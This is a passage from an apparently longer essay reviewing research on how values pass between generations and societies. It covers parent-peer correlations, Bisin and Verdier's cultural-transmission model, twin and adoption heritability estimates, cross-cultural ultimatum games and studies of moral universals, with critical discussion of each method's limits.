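These monkeys had to learn to fear snakes, but the same lesson had almost no effect when the object was a flower. This is a clear example of the pattern behind Yudkowsky's detached lever argument, in which a visible lesson works only because of less visible mechanisms in the learner. However, fear of snakes is a narrow response to an ancient danger, while a value such as honesty is much broader. The experiments make it plausible that people are prepared to learn some values more easily than others, but they don't show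 which ones.

### Students, parents and friends

In 1982 Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman, with Chen and Dornbusch, looked for vertical and horizontal transmission among undergraduates. They put 38 questions, most of them yes-or-no, to biology students, their parents and two friends per student. The questions ranged from church attendance and voter registration to UFOs. Tamariz, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents*, describe the results and report their own larger survey, centred on 1,905 Australian students.

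The 1982 study had answers from both parents of 203 students. The correlation between parents and students was 0.57 for religion and 0.32 for politics, where 0 means no resemblance and 1 means a perfect match. For the 98 students with answers from two friends, the correlations with friends ranged from 0.05 to 0.20 across all topics. In the Australian data, the correlations with parents were almost the same, at 0.59 and 0.31, but the correlations between friends were higher, at 0.41 for religion and 0.24 for politics.

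Tamariz and colleagues also sorted 582 students by whether their parents and friends scored above average on each trait. On environmentalism, 71% of students scored high if both parents and friends did, 51% if only the parents did, 54% if only the friends did, and 38% if neither did. These counts give rough values for the transmission equation. Ignoring friends, about 37% of environmentalist parents had a child who wasn't one (*a*), and about 45% of other parents had a child who was (*b*). At those rates, one generation would close about four-fifths of the gap between any starting share of environmentalists and the long-run share. Religion persists more from one generation to the next. The researchers estimate that religious parents raised a student's chance of being religious by 42 percentage points, and religious friends by 18.

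All of this is evidence of resemblance, which may or may not come from influence. Parents also pass on genes, students choose friends who are like them, and children sometimes change their parents' views, perhaps especially on the environment. Like twin studies within one country, the correlations miss whatever a whole population shares.

Parents' actions may matter more than their teaching. *Cultural transmission and religious belief*, an analysis of international survey data, found that people's belief correlated with their parents' visible religious acts. Earlier studies had found that such acts predicted belief better than a religious upbringing did.

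### Parents who teach harder when outnumbered

The basic copying model implies that a minority with less effective parents will disappear, and that smaller minorities will disappear faster. Bisin and Verdier point out that this fits the history of many minorities poorly. Immigrants to the United States didn't blend quickly into a single culture, though until the 1960s many social scientists expected them to. Basques, Catalans and Quebecers also stayed attached to their languages and customs inside larger states.

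In *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, Bisin and Verdier (2001) propose that parents adjust how much effort they put into teaching their values according to how common those values are. They assume "imperfect empathy", meaning that parents want the best for their children but judge what is best by their own values, and so prefer children who share them. Teaching takes effort, and parents in a majority can do less of it because a child who ignores them will probably pick up the same value from the neighbours, which parents in a minority can't count on.

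A simple version shows how large the difference can be. Let *q* be the share of people with a parent's trait, and let *V* measure how much the parent minds having a child without it. If teaching that succeeds with probability *d* costs *d*²/2, the parent does best to choose

*d* = (1 − *q*)*V*

With *V* at 0.5 for everyone, parents in a 10% minority choose a *d* of 0.45, and parents in the majority choose 0.05. About half of the minority's children end up with their parents' trait, compared with about 90% of the majority's. The minority still grows from 10% to 13.6%, because the majority's children who adopt the minority trait outnumber the minority's children who don't. The shares settle when both groups teach equally hard, so neither trait dies out. By the same logic, a government that attacks a minority's culture may provoke parents into defending it, as some bans on minority languages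 have done.

The evidence that Bisin and Verdier review mostly supports the model in the case of religion. In American survey data from 1972 to 1996, rates of intermarriage and religious upbringing were consistent with Protestants, Catholics and Jews strongly wanting their children to share their faith. American demand for private religious schooling also fell as a religious minority's share of the population rose, as one would expect if parents make less effort to pass on their faith when more people around them share it. But a study of education in Britain found that family and neighbourhood reinforced each other, and in that case the model predicts that one trait will eventually displace the others. Parents may also choose not to resist the majority's trait when it would help their children. For example, a family that speaks a minority language at home may still want its children to speak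 the language that gets them jobs.

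## Twin and adoption studies of values

Twin and adoption studies are the main attempt to separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing, which surveys of students and their parents can't do. In arguing against shard theory, Miller relied on these studies to claim that the home a child grows up in has little lasting effect on how her values differ from other people's. That claim holds up fairly well for general value priorities, but less well for party affiliation, religious denomination and some political attitudes.

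### From resemblance to percentages

Identical twins come from a single fertilised egg and have essentially the same genes. Fraternal twins come from two eggs and share, on average, half of the genes that vary between people, as ordinary siblings do. Twins of either kind usually grow up in the same home. If identical twins agree on a value more than fraternal twins do, their greater genetic similarity is the obvious explanation.

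To put numbers on this, researchers divide the variation in a trait into three shares that add up to 1. Heritability, *h*², goes with genetic differences. The shared environment, *c*², covers whatever makes people raised in the same home alike, apart from genes. The non-shared environment, *e*², covers whatever makes them differ, together with errors of measurement. Identical twins have all of the first two in common, while fraternal twins have half of the first and all of the second. The correlations between twins should therefore be

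*r*(identical) = *h*² + *c*²

*r*(fraternal) = ½*h*² + *c*²

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves half of *h*². The rest follows, and gives the formulas that bear the name of the geneticist Douglas Falconer:

*h*² = 2 × [*r*(identical) − *r*(fraternal)]

*c*² = 2 × *r*(fraternal) − *r*(identical)

*e*² = 1 − *r*(identical)

Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.60 on some value and fraternal twins at 0.45. Heritability is twice the difference, or 0.30. The shared environment is twice the fraternal correlation minus the identical correlation, which is also 0.30, and the remaining 0.40 is non-shared environment and error. Modern studies usually fit a statistical model instead of using these formulas, but the reasoning is much the same.

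The genetic share includes effects that run through other people. Steven Byrnes's essay *Heritability* repeats an example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks, who imagined a society that starves, bullies and neglects children with red hair. Many of these children would grow up with low IQ scores, and the genes for red hair would look like genes for low IQ. A milder version of this could happen with values. If adults readily trust a child with a calm temperament, and she comes to value trust as a result, a twin study will count that effect as genetic. This is correct by the definition of heritability, even though she learned the value from the people around her.

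### Where the estimates can go wrong

Falconer's formulas assume that growing up as identical twins does not in itself make two people's values more alike than growing up as fraternal twins does (the equal-environments assumption). Identical twins more often share a bedroom and have the same friends. This doesn't bias the estimate if bedrooms and friends have no effect on the value in question, or if the twins have the same friends because their genes give them similar tastes. But if being treated as identical twins produced even 0.05 of the correlation of 0.60 in the example, the true heritability would be 0.20 instead of 0.30, because the formula doubles any such error.

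Hatemi, Hibbing and colleagues, in *Not by Twins Alone* (2010), tested the assumption indirectly with a survey of about 30,000 American twins and their relatives. Fraternal twins are no closer genetically than ordinary siblings, so if being treated as a twin made people's politics more alike, fraternal twins should agree more than ordinary siblings do. The researchers compared the two groups on 28 political and social attitudes, separately for men and women, and found a statistically significant extra effect of being a twin in only six of the 56 tests. However, this comparison can't detect the effects of treatment that only identical twins receive, such as people constantly mistaking one for the other.

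They also point out that identical twins are no more alike in their political attitudes than fraternal twins throughout adolescence, and that a difference appears only after they leave home. If being treated more alike in childhood were the cause, its effect would have to be delayed for years. This is persuasive evidence against an effect of childhood treatment, but adult life could still have an effect, for example if identical twins keep in closer touch. Other researchers have studied twins whose parents were wrong about whether they were identical or fraternal, and the results generally support the assumption. The behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer, whom Byrnes quotes at length, considers it reasonable but advises people not to obsess over the second decimal place of a heritability estimate.

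A different error makes the formulas underestimate genetic influence. They assume that parents are no more alike in the genes that affect a trait than two strangers would be. Hatemi and colleagues found that the correlation between spouses was 0.005 for extraversion and 0.23 for height, but 0.65 for an overall index of liberal and conservative attitudes. Most of this political similarity seems to come from whom people choose to marry, because couples don't grow much more alike over the years. Children of like-minded parents get similar genes from both sides, so fraternal twins share more than half of the genes that affect these attitudes. If they shared 60% in the example above, heritability would be about 0.38 and the shared environment 0.22.

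The formulas can also give impossible answers. Among the German children that Kandler and colleagues studied, identical twins correlated at 0.49 on the importance of achievement, and same-sex fraternal twins at only 0.04. Falconer's formulas would put heritability at 0.90 and the shared environment's contribution at −0.41, but a share of variation cannot be negative. One explanation is that some genes affect a trait only in combination. Identical twins share all of these combinations and fraternal twins share few, so fraternal twins are much less than half as similar. Chance probably contributed too, since opposite-sex fraternal twins correlated at 0.20. Studies that include parents and ordinary siblings as well as twins can allow for several of these problems at once.

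### Value priorities in childhood

*Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values. In most studies, and for most values, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. Statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%. The shared environment generally had weaker effects, and the non-shared environment contributed to every value. The range leaves out estimates that the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero, so it overstates the weakest genetic influences. It is also too wide to justify quoting a single heritability for "values".

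The German study is more informative about parents because Kandler and colleagues had questionnaires from 388 biological mothers and 249 biological fathers as well as 399 pairs of twins. They could therefore test whether children resembled their parents more than shared genes would predict. On average across eight values, genetic differences accounted for 26% of the variation and the non-shared environment for 65%. Influences that the twins shared but didn't get from their parents, perhaps including friends, accounted for 7%. The parents' own priorities accounted for about 1%, and another 1% came from parents giving their children both a genetic inclination and a home that suited it. Correcting for unreliable answers raised the genetic share to 37% and lowered the non-shared share to 50%, but left the parents' contribution at about 1%.

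The researchers concluded that they had no evidence of parental influence beyond genes. However, their tables suggest a slight influence on security, which means wanting safety and stability. They detected no genetic influence on this value, and the parents' priorities accounted for 4% of the variation. That is a small share for children aged 7 to 11 who were living at home, when one might have expected parents to matter most.

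Even 4% is a larger effect than it looks, because a share of variance is a squared quantity. An influence that accounts for 4% of the variation correlates with the outcome at 0.2. If one home encourages security much less than average and another much more, so that they are two standard deviations apart, their children would differ in the outcome by 0.4 of a standard deviation on average. (The standard deviation is a measure of spread, and about two-thirds of people lie within one of the average.) That is roughly the difference between a person in the middle of the population and one who ranks above 66% of people. A parent who cares about the outcome could reasonably think that difference worth some effort.

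A study like this also can't detect a lesson that every family teaches successfully. Kandler and colleagues suggest that parents may teach their children which values matter most for getting along in society, which could be why both generations rated benevolence high and power low­est. But the children didn't copy their parents' whole ranking. They rated hedonism about 0.8 points above their own average on the six-point scale, while their parents rated it about 0.2 points below theirs.

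### The largest share is the least understood

The non-shared environment share includes measurement error, luck and some biological differences, so a large share doesn't prove that friends or teachers shape values in ways that parents can't. A twin may answer a questionnaire differently on a bad day, or happen to make a friend who introduces her to a job and a husband. Identical twins also differ by about 360 new mutations on average, according to a study that Byrnes cites.

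Researchers have had little success in finding systematic causes. They have measured differences in how parents treat two siblings, in the siblings' friends and teachers, and in their birth order. In the review by Turkheimer and Waldron that Byrnes relies on, none of these differences had an effect on adult outcomes distinguishable from zero. The causes may be too many and too accidental to study, a possibility Turkheimer calls the "gloomy prospect". Anyone who wants to change people's values therefore can't easily identify a cause within the 65% to act on.

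The non-shared environment may also include parental influence. Two siblings can react to their father's strictness in opposite ways, one coming to respect authority and the other to resent it. His influence would be large, but it would make the siblings different, so the study would count it as non-shared.

Researchers can better isolate the influence of schooling because twins sometimes leave education at different stages. People with more education score lower on right-wing authoritarianism, a preference for obedience, convention and collective security. In *The relationship between educational attainment and Right-Wing Authoritarianism*, Eftedal, Kleppesto and colleagues (2026) used differences within pairs of twins to separate the effects of schooling from those of genes and family. Petrova (2026) reports in *How a twin study untangled the surprising roots of authoritarian political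 beliefs* that schooling may directly explain part of the link, but that most of it has other causes. Researchers who simply compared graduates with other people would have wrongly attributed the whole link to schooling.

### Children who grow up with other people's parents

Adoption studies separate the effects of genes and upbringing more directly than twin studies do. An adopted child gets her genes from one pair of parents and is raised by another, so if she resembles her adoptive parents, the home is the likely reason. Adoption studies don't require the equal-environments assumption, and effects that depend on combinations of genes don't distort their results in the same way.

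Willoughby and colleagues (2021), in *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes*, studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were more than 30 years old. For most of the seven political attitudes measured, both parents influenced their children through both genes and the home environment. Genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism, while the home environment had the largest effects on political orientation and egalitarianism. Most of the children had been adults for at least a decade and had had time to drop their parents' views, so the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the effects of upbringing disappear in adulthood.

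Adoption studies have biases of their own. Turkheimer notes that babies of better-off mothers tend to go to better-off adoptive families, which can exaggerate the effect of upbringing by making children resemble their adoptive parents for unrelated reasons. But very few adoptive homes are destitute or violent, so adoption studies will find smaller effects than studies that cover every home in the country.

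An older study reached a conclusion closer to Miller's. In *Authoritarianism revisited*, McCourt, Bouchard and colleagues combined 77 pairs of twins who had grown up apart with 857 pairs who had grown up together. Genes accounted for about half of the variation in right-wing authoritarianism, and among the adopted twins, measures of the home were unrelated to it. Twins raised apart are rare, so 77 pairs is a large sample of them, but it is still small enough to miss a modest effect of the home.

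Genes and homes can also change each other's effects, so no single percentage describes either. Cesarini and colleagues (2014) found in *Prebirth factors, postbirth factors, and voting* that adopted children in Sweden were more likely to vote as adults if their biological parents voted, and also if their adoptive parents did. The adoptive home made more difference to those whose biological mothers did not vote. Voting is a habit, and people can vote for many reasons besides a sense of duty. But if values work the same way, a home may have the most effect on the children initially least inclined to a value, and an average over all children will understate its effect on them.

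### Does the influence of home fade?

Much of the evidence that the shared environment's influence fades with age comes from studies of religiousness. In 2005 Koenig and colleagues asked male twins with an average age of 33 how religious they were now and how religious they had been while growing up. Discover's *Heritability of religiosity* quotes the results. Ratings of religiousness while growing up correlated at 0.69 for identical twins and 0.59 for fraternal twins. For current religiousness, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.42. Falconer's formulas put the shared environment's share of the variation at 0.49 in youth and 0.22 in adulthood, with heritability rising from 0.20 to 0.40. The study's own model estimated a larger change, with the shared environment falling from 56% to 18% and heritability rising from 12% to 44%.

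A teenager whose parents take him to church every Sunday behaves religiously whether or not he believes. Once he can choose whether to go, his own inclinations have more influence. On this reading, some of the apparent transmission in adolescence was outward compliance. However, the men were recalling their youth, and brothers may remember their family's churchgoing better than their own convictions, which would make them look more alike than they were.

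The change with age seems even sharper for political attitudes. *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes* (2009) reports that family and other shared influences were important in adolescence. In the early twenties, a sizeable genetic influence appeared among people who had left their parents' home, and it remained stable through adult life. Byrnes attributes such changes to children learning from their own rewards.

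A newer study did not find the same pattern. Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, used data from 1,440 German families with twins aged about 15, 21 and 27. They measured authoritarianism and social dominance orientation, a preference for a society in which some groups stand above others. They had predicted that genetic differences would account for more of the variation in the older groups, and that the tendency of parents to supply both the genes for an attitude and a home that encourages it would decline. Neither the genetic share nor this tendency changed significantly with age.

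*Family environments shape authoritarian traits differently than dominance preferences* (Petrova, 2026) reports that, to the researchers' surprise, influences that only the twins shared had no detectable effect on authoritarianism at 15 but were important among the adults. The researchers suspect that twins talk more about politics with each other and their friends once they can vote. This weakens the argument that any special effect of being a twin would have to lie dormant after childhood, because such an effect might begin only in adulthood. But each family took part in this measurement only once, so the three age groups are also three birth cohorts of German twins, and the difference between them may not be due to age.

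Together with the adoption study of people over 30, these results show that the fading of family influence is common but not universal. It is clearest for religiousness, where parents can require attendance for years but cannot require belief.

### Labels and leanings

A popular way to reconcile these findings is to say that upbringing determines which groups people identify with, while genes shape their dispositions. On this view, a child raised by Catholic Democrats becomes a Catholic and a Democrat, but her genes have more to do with how devout and how liberal she is. Pinker similarly distinguishes a person's particular religion from her degree of religiosity. Byrnes describes political parties in the same way. People pick a party early, largely from the culture around them, and often never change it, but each party includes people of many temperaments. He compares party affiliation to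 a regional accent, which children acquire early and then keep for life.

*Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?* (Alford, Funk and Hibbing, 2005) brought the political half of this contrast to political scientists' attention. The best evidence for it comes from the Virginia families that Hatemi and colleagues analysed. In the table, "leaning" is a person's position on an index of all 28 attitudes, such as those on school prayer and property tax.

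| Source of the differences between people | Party, men | Party, women | Leaning, men | Leaning, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | 13% | 10% | 58% | 34% |
| Parents' influence apart from genes | 16% | 22% | 1% | 9% |
| Other influences shared with siblings or a twin | 22% | 22% | 1% | 5% |
| Genes and home pulling the same way | 11% | 10% | 1% | 16% |
| Individual experience | 38% | 36% | 1% | 1% |
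| Measurement error | part of the row above | part of the row above | 38% | 34% |

The contrast is large, but some of the figures are hard to believe. An individual-experience share of 1% would mean that almost nothing that happened to one twin and not the other had a lasting effect on their politics. It is also unclear why genes should matter so much more for men's leanings than for women's. Among women, a quarter of the variation in leaning involves parents in some way, if one includes the cases where genes and home influence leaning in the same direction.

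Willoughby and colleagues' results are a more serious problem for the slogan. In the adoptive families they studied, political orientation was one of the two attitudes that the parental home influenced most, even though it is clearly a leaning. Religiousness did fit the slogan, since it showed a large genetic effect.

Authoritarianism is another exception. Kandler, Instinske and Bell found that parents influenced it through the home as well as through genes, but they found no significant home influence on social dominance, which is also a leaning. After correction for measurement error, experiences that family members didn't share accounted for 37% of the variation in social dominance but only 14% in authoritarianism. According to Petrova, the researchers' explanation is that authoritarianism concerns obedience and convention, which families deal with every day when they set rules or keep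 a religious tradition, while social dominance concerns the ranking of social groups, which comes up less often at home.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with the adoption results. Adoptive parents had a particularly large influence on egalitarianism, which is close to the opposite of wanting some groups above others. The two studies used different designs and questionnaires, and the German one measured each attitude with only four questions. Until someone measures both attitudes in the same families, it is better to conclude that parents influence some leanings and not others, and that we don't yet know what determines which.

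### Children who mistake their parents' party

Even where the home clearly matters, as with party identification, parents may not be passing on what they think they are. Ojeda and Hatemi (2015), in *Accounting for the Child in the Transmission of Party Identification*, split the process into two steps. The child first works out which party a parent supports, then adopts or rejects it. Suppose two Republican parents have a daughter who follows them and a son who wrongly thinks they are Democrats and becomes a Republican to reject their party. In an ordinary survey, both children would count as cases of successful transmission.

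In a 1988 survey of American families, respondents reported their own party and that of their relatives. In 47% of 4,963 mother-child pairs, the child knew the mother's party and shared it. In another 23%, the child knew it and had rejected it. In the remaining 30%, the child was wrong about the mother's party. Some of these mistakes were probably small, since the survey distinguished between people who "always" and "usually" supported a party. But a second survey, from 2006 and 2008, offered only Republican, Democrat or independent, and a third of the children still misidentified their mother's party.

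In the earlier survey, 67% of the children who were right about their mother's party had adopted it. Among those who were wrong, 61% had adopted the party they believed was hers. Children seem to follow the views they think a parent holds almost as closely when they are mistaken as when they are right. But they may instead have chosen their own party first and assumed that their mother agreed. The survey collected both answers at the same time, so it can't show which came first.

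Either way, fewer than half of these children had knowingly adopted a parent's party, even though parents are supposed to be better at passing on party than any other political trait. Some of the resemblance within families must come from elsewhere, such as the neighbourhood, the local church or friends whose parents vote the same way. The finding also shows how a parent can unintentionally make siblings differ, and so add to the non-shared environment. This can happen when two sisters disagree about what their mother stands for and each adopts the views she thinks their mother holds.

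### Practices that everyone or no one has met

Twin and adoption studies miss influences that reach everyone in the sample, such as a German childhood in the study of value priorities, and influences that reach almost no one. In the earlier example, genes account for 30% of the variation in some value, the home for 30% and everything else for 40%. Suppose the average score is 50, the standard deviation is 10, and a new way of raising children adds 10 points to a child's score, which is a very large effect. Suppose also that families take it up regardless of their genes or their other habits.

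| Homes that use the new practice | Average score | Heritability | Shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 in 100 | 50.1 | 30% | 31% |
| Half | 55 | 24% | 44% |
| All | 60 | 30% | 30% |

A twin study would easily detect the practice if half of all homes used it, but would almost certainly miss it if only one home in a hundred did. Once every home used it, the estimates would return to their original values, even though the average child would score higher than 84% of the previous generation.

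Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna argue in *Cultural evolution of genetic heritability* (2022) that heritability depends on how a culture changes, including how fast new practices appear and how widely they spread. High heritability may therefore indicate that a culture is uniform rather than that its influence is weak.

Byrnes thinks parents overrate how much they shape the adults their children become, but he accepts much the same limit. He writes that the usual finding of small family effects applies to reasonably common, middle-class ways of bringing up children in rich countries, and doesn't cover severe neglect, new technologies or skills that hardly any parent has. He suggests that a child adopted by the psychiatrist David Burns, a pioneer of cognitive behavioural therapy, might be unusually good at handling her emotions for the rest of her life. Twin studies can't test this, because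 almost nobody grows up with such a father.

Within rich countries, for example, the adoptive home has little effect on adult IQ, but children adopted from very poor countries into rich ones end up with higher adult IQs. Studies of values often use samples that are just as narrow. Kandler and colleagues classed all their families as upper middle, middle or lower middle class, so their finding that parents' priorities made little difference applies to the range of homes that middle-class Germans provided in 2005. That range excludes collective nurseries, state boarding schools, strict religious communes and life in another century.

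Political attitudes can be strongly heritable and still depend strongly on culture. Hatemi and colleagues estimated that genes accounted for 48% of the variation in men's attitudes to nuclear power and 13% in women's. Nuclear power had been a public issue for only a generation or two, too short a time for genes specific to it to evolve. Hatemi and colleagues suggest that genes act on something older, such as sensitivity to threat, and that the way a society frames an issue determines which side a sensitive person takes. If the same twins had grown up in 1900, their genes might still have inclined them towards caution or boldness, but they would have had no opinion about nuclear power.

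## What differs and what recurs across societies

Twin studies within one country can't detect the effects of teaching shared across that country, so evidence about a culture's influence has to come from comparing societies. How much people will give a stranger varies greatly between societies, but people in most nations rank their values in nearly the same order, and societies all over the world praise people who help their relatives.

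### Dividing money with a stranger

In the ultimatum game, a researcher gives two players a sum of money, and one of them, the proposer, offers the other, the responder, a share. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. Students in many countries most often offer half, and they refuse offers of 20% about half the time. By contrast, responders who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and proposers who expected this would offer as little as possible.

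In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich found a different pattern among the Machiguenga, who farm forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon. Many of them offered only 15%, and responders almost never refused. *'Economic Man' in Cross-cultural Perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) compared games from 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. Each of the 564 pairs played once, anonymously, for at least a day's wages. Five of the societies illustrate the range.

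| People | Average offer | Offers refused | Sharing in everyday life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera (Indonesia) | 57% | 4 of 20, all invented by the researcher | Whaling crews divide the catch by fixed shares |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 | Hunters give up their own share of the meat |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 | An unrequested gift puts the receiver in debt |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 | People share meat, but some hunters sneak it home after dark |
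| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 | Families share little with outsiders |

Tiny offers were not common in any of the 15 societies, so assuming pure selfishness predicted proposers' behaviour badly in all of them. But average offers varied far more across these societies than among students in Pittsburgh, Jerusalem and Tokyo. The Au even refused offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates a large obligation.

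Two features of a society predicted its average offer: how much people's livelihoods depended on cooperating outside the immediate family, and market integration, an index that combined trade with settlement size and political complexity. Together they accounted for 47% of the variation between the averages. Sex, age, schooling and wealth predicted almost nothing. The rankings behind this result were rough, since the fieldworkers made them by standing in a line and swapping places until nobody needed to move. The data also can't establish whether markets make people generous or generous people find it easier to trade.

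Neighbouring peoples provide better evidence that culture matters. The Achuar and Quichua of Conambo, in Ecuador, often meet and intermarry. The researcher paired them at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same chance of a refusal, but the Achuar offered 43% on average and the Quichua 25%. There were only about 15 pairs in each group, so chance may have exaggerated the gap. Still, because the two groups live side by side, the most likely explanation for the difference is something they had learned.

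The players had not necessarily learned a value. A proposer may offer 40% because she cares about fairness or because she expects a lower offer to be refused. In most groups where Henrich and colleagues could check, the average offer was just above what a very pessimistic proposer would have thought safe. The researchers also ran the dictator game, in which the other player can't refuse, in three societies. The average gift was 20% among the Hadza, 31% among the Orma of Kenya and 32% among the Tsimane of Bolivia, or between 60% and 86% of what the same groups offered in the ultimatum game. Most of the generosity therefore remained without the threat of refusal, though the researcher was still there to see it.

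Some of the variation also seems too changeable to reflect lasting values. Hadza in the largest camp offered 40% on average and those in smaller camps 27%, even though people move freely between camps. Across all the societies, group membership accounted for only about 12% of the variation between individual offers. Growing up Machiguenga rather than Aché makes a large difference to the average offer, but individuals in either group can still be stingy or generous.

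### The daughters of immigrants

Societies differ in their laws, wages and schools as well as in their values, and any of these could produce different behaviour. Studying immigrants' children helps separate the effect of values from the other effects, because the children live under one country's institutions while their parents grew up under another's. *Culture: An Empirical Investigation of Beliefs, Work, and Fertility* (Fernández and Fogli, 2009) applies this idea to American-born women with immigrant parents.

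For each daughter of immigrants to the United States, Fernández and Fogli looked up past rates of women's employment and childbearing in her family's country of origin. These figures predicted how much the daughters worked and how many children they had, even after allowing for education and the characteristics of their husbands. The figures reflect the country's economy and institutions as well as its beliefs about women's roles, but a woman in Chicago doesn't face the job market of her parents' homeland, so the beliefs are the likely reason for the link. In an earlier version of the paper, Fernández and Fogli add that the effect was stronger where ethnic groups clustered in the same neighbourhoods, so neighbours may have helped parents pass on these beliefs.

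The finding about children is more secure than the finding about work. Victor Gay (2023), in *A Verification and Reproduction of Fernández and Fogli (2009)*, reproduced the results from the original data, but the finding about work did not hold up in other samples of the same population of women in 1970. Emigrants may also not have been typical of the countries they left.

In 2021 Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn reported that tradition matters less today to people whose ancestors lived with a variable climate, which would make sense if old customs had often stopped being useful to those ancestors. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, compared Giuliano and Nunn's descriptions of their analyses with their computer code and found several major inconsistencies. A published correction addresses only some of them. The idea remains plausible, but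 the evidence for it is now doubtful.

### A ranking that most nations share

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, found that value priorities are broadly similar across nations, even though culture can change how many children people want. Respondents rated single values, such as honesty or wealth, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"), and Schwartz and Bardi averaged these ratings into scores for Schwartz's ten basic values. They used roughly representative samples from 13 nations, as well as about 14,000 teachers from 56 nations and about 19,000 students from 54.

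Benevolence ranked first in the representative samples, followed by self-direction and universalism. Security, conformity, achievement and hedonism were in the middle, then stimulation and tradition, with power last. The typical nation's scores correlated at about 0.9 with the average of the other nations. For Chile, the least typical of the 13 nations, the correlation was still 0.80.

Societies can differ widely on individual values even when the correlation is this high. Singaporean teachers rated self-direction 1.5 standard deviations below the international average for teachers. American students were 1.7 standard deviations below the student average on universalism and 1.7 above it on achievement, yet they still put benevolence first and power last. Agreement on the highest and lowest values can keep a correlation high while societies differ on the values in between. Among students,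 the typical correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.82 when Schwartz and Bardi compared only the order of the ten values.

The clearest exceptions were the samples of black African teachers and students, and students from Fiji and the Philippines, who rated conformity highest and gave self-direction unusually little importance. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that the African respondents grew up in households of more than ten people on average, where family life would be impossible without strict rules. They similarly explain the usual ranking by what any group needs, which is for its members to get on with each other, do useful work and satisfy some of their own desires, in that order of importance. Benevolence helps members get on with each other, and the pursuit of power threatens this. The account is sensible, but they fitted it to a ranking they had already found.

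The ranking also matters for the New Soviet Man argument, because people in most countries already say that benevolence and universalism matter more to them than power, achievement and hedonism. After decades of communist government, Eastern European teachers' rankings were about as close to the international average as those of Western European teachers (0.89 against 0.91). A state that wants selfless citizens therefore has little to gain from changing which values they say matter most. It has to change what they do when helping a stranger would disadvantage their own family, which a questionnaire about abstract values barely measures.

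### Lists of universals

Surveys of teachers and students leave out most of the societies that anthropologists have described. In his 1991 book *Human Universals*, Donald Brown proposed a list of things found in every known society. The moral entries include reciprocity, generosity, empathy, hospitality, sexual modesty and property. Brown compiled the list from other anthropologists' writing, without counting cases in a fixed sample of societies. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, point out that the book gives no data for these claims, and treat them as hypotheses.

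The researchers' own theory is that morality consists of biological and cultural solutions to the problems of living together. It predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of cooperation. To test this, they took 60 societies, including the Maasai and the Highland Scots, from a large archive of ethnographies (anthropologists' descriptions of particular peoples). They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and noted whether each described any of the seven as good or bad.

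| Behaviour | Societies with evidence of approval | Agreement between coders (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 54 of 60 | 0.75 |
| Helping relatives | 47 | 0.52 |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 0.47 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 | 0.66 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | 0.56 |
| Bravery | 32 | 0.65 |
| Dividing disputed resources fairly | 9 | 0.14 |

Of 962 judgements, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, in the Pacific, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft as a display of dominance. Other passages about Chuuk describe people approving of respect for property.

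The low figure for fairness doesn't mean that most societies are indifferent to it, because Curry and colleagues counted only the division of something in dispute and left out general praise for sharing. They also found more of the seven behaviours in societies with more text in the archive, so many of the missing behaviours probably existed but weren't recorded in the ethnographies.

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 societies with software that counts words associated with each behaviour. They again found most of the seven behaviours in most societies. However, the ethnographies came from the same archive, and the researchers and five colleagues who already knew the theory started the word lists.

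### Does "everywhere" mean "innate"?

A practice can be universal because every society faces the same problem, so the universality of these seven concerns does not show that evolution built them into the human mind. Every people that fishes from boats makes them watertight, for example, without needing an instinct to do so. Similarly, anyone who has to raise helpless infants, survive bad harvests and store food that others could steal will find that some rules work better than others. Parents in every society could teach all seven behaviours without their children having any special inclination towards them.

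In a published comment on the 60-society study, the psychologist Paul Bloom complained that it leaves open which parts of morality are innate and which are learned. Curry and colleagues replied that if inborn adaptations play a part, each of the seven areas of morality should be moderately heritable. Heritability would be a poor test of innateness, since having ten fingers is innate but not heritable, and attitudes to nuclear power are heritable but not innate.

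Societies can also resemble each other because they share ancestors or borrowed from their neighbours, which anthropologists call Galton's problem. The archive's designers chose the 60 societies partly to reduce it, but the sample still includes several peoples with a long Christian history, such as the Serbs and the Amhara of Ethiopia, and several Muslim ones, such as the Kurds and the Somali, so these peoples did not arrive at their rules about theft independently. Schwartz and Bardi checked their own data for borrowing by testing whether nations resembled their own region more than the rest of the world, and found that outside Africa they hardly did. However, this check can't detect an influence that has reached nearly every region, such as modern schooling, and the teachers and students in their samples have had more schooling than most people.

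Researchers' choice of categories can also make a value look universal. Coders in the 60-society study were told to treat the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, and "helping relatives" covered both nursing a frail relative and avenging a relative's death. Two of the researchers who proposed the theory did the first round of coding, although a third coder who didn't know the hypothesis checked the relevant paragraphs. The coders often disagreed about whether a passage counted, but never about whether it was approving or disapproving. The lack of societies that condemn cooperation is therefore probably real, but the number of societies in which a behaviour appears is much less certain.

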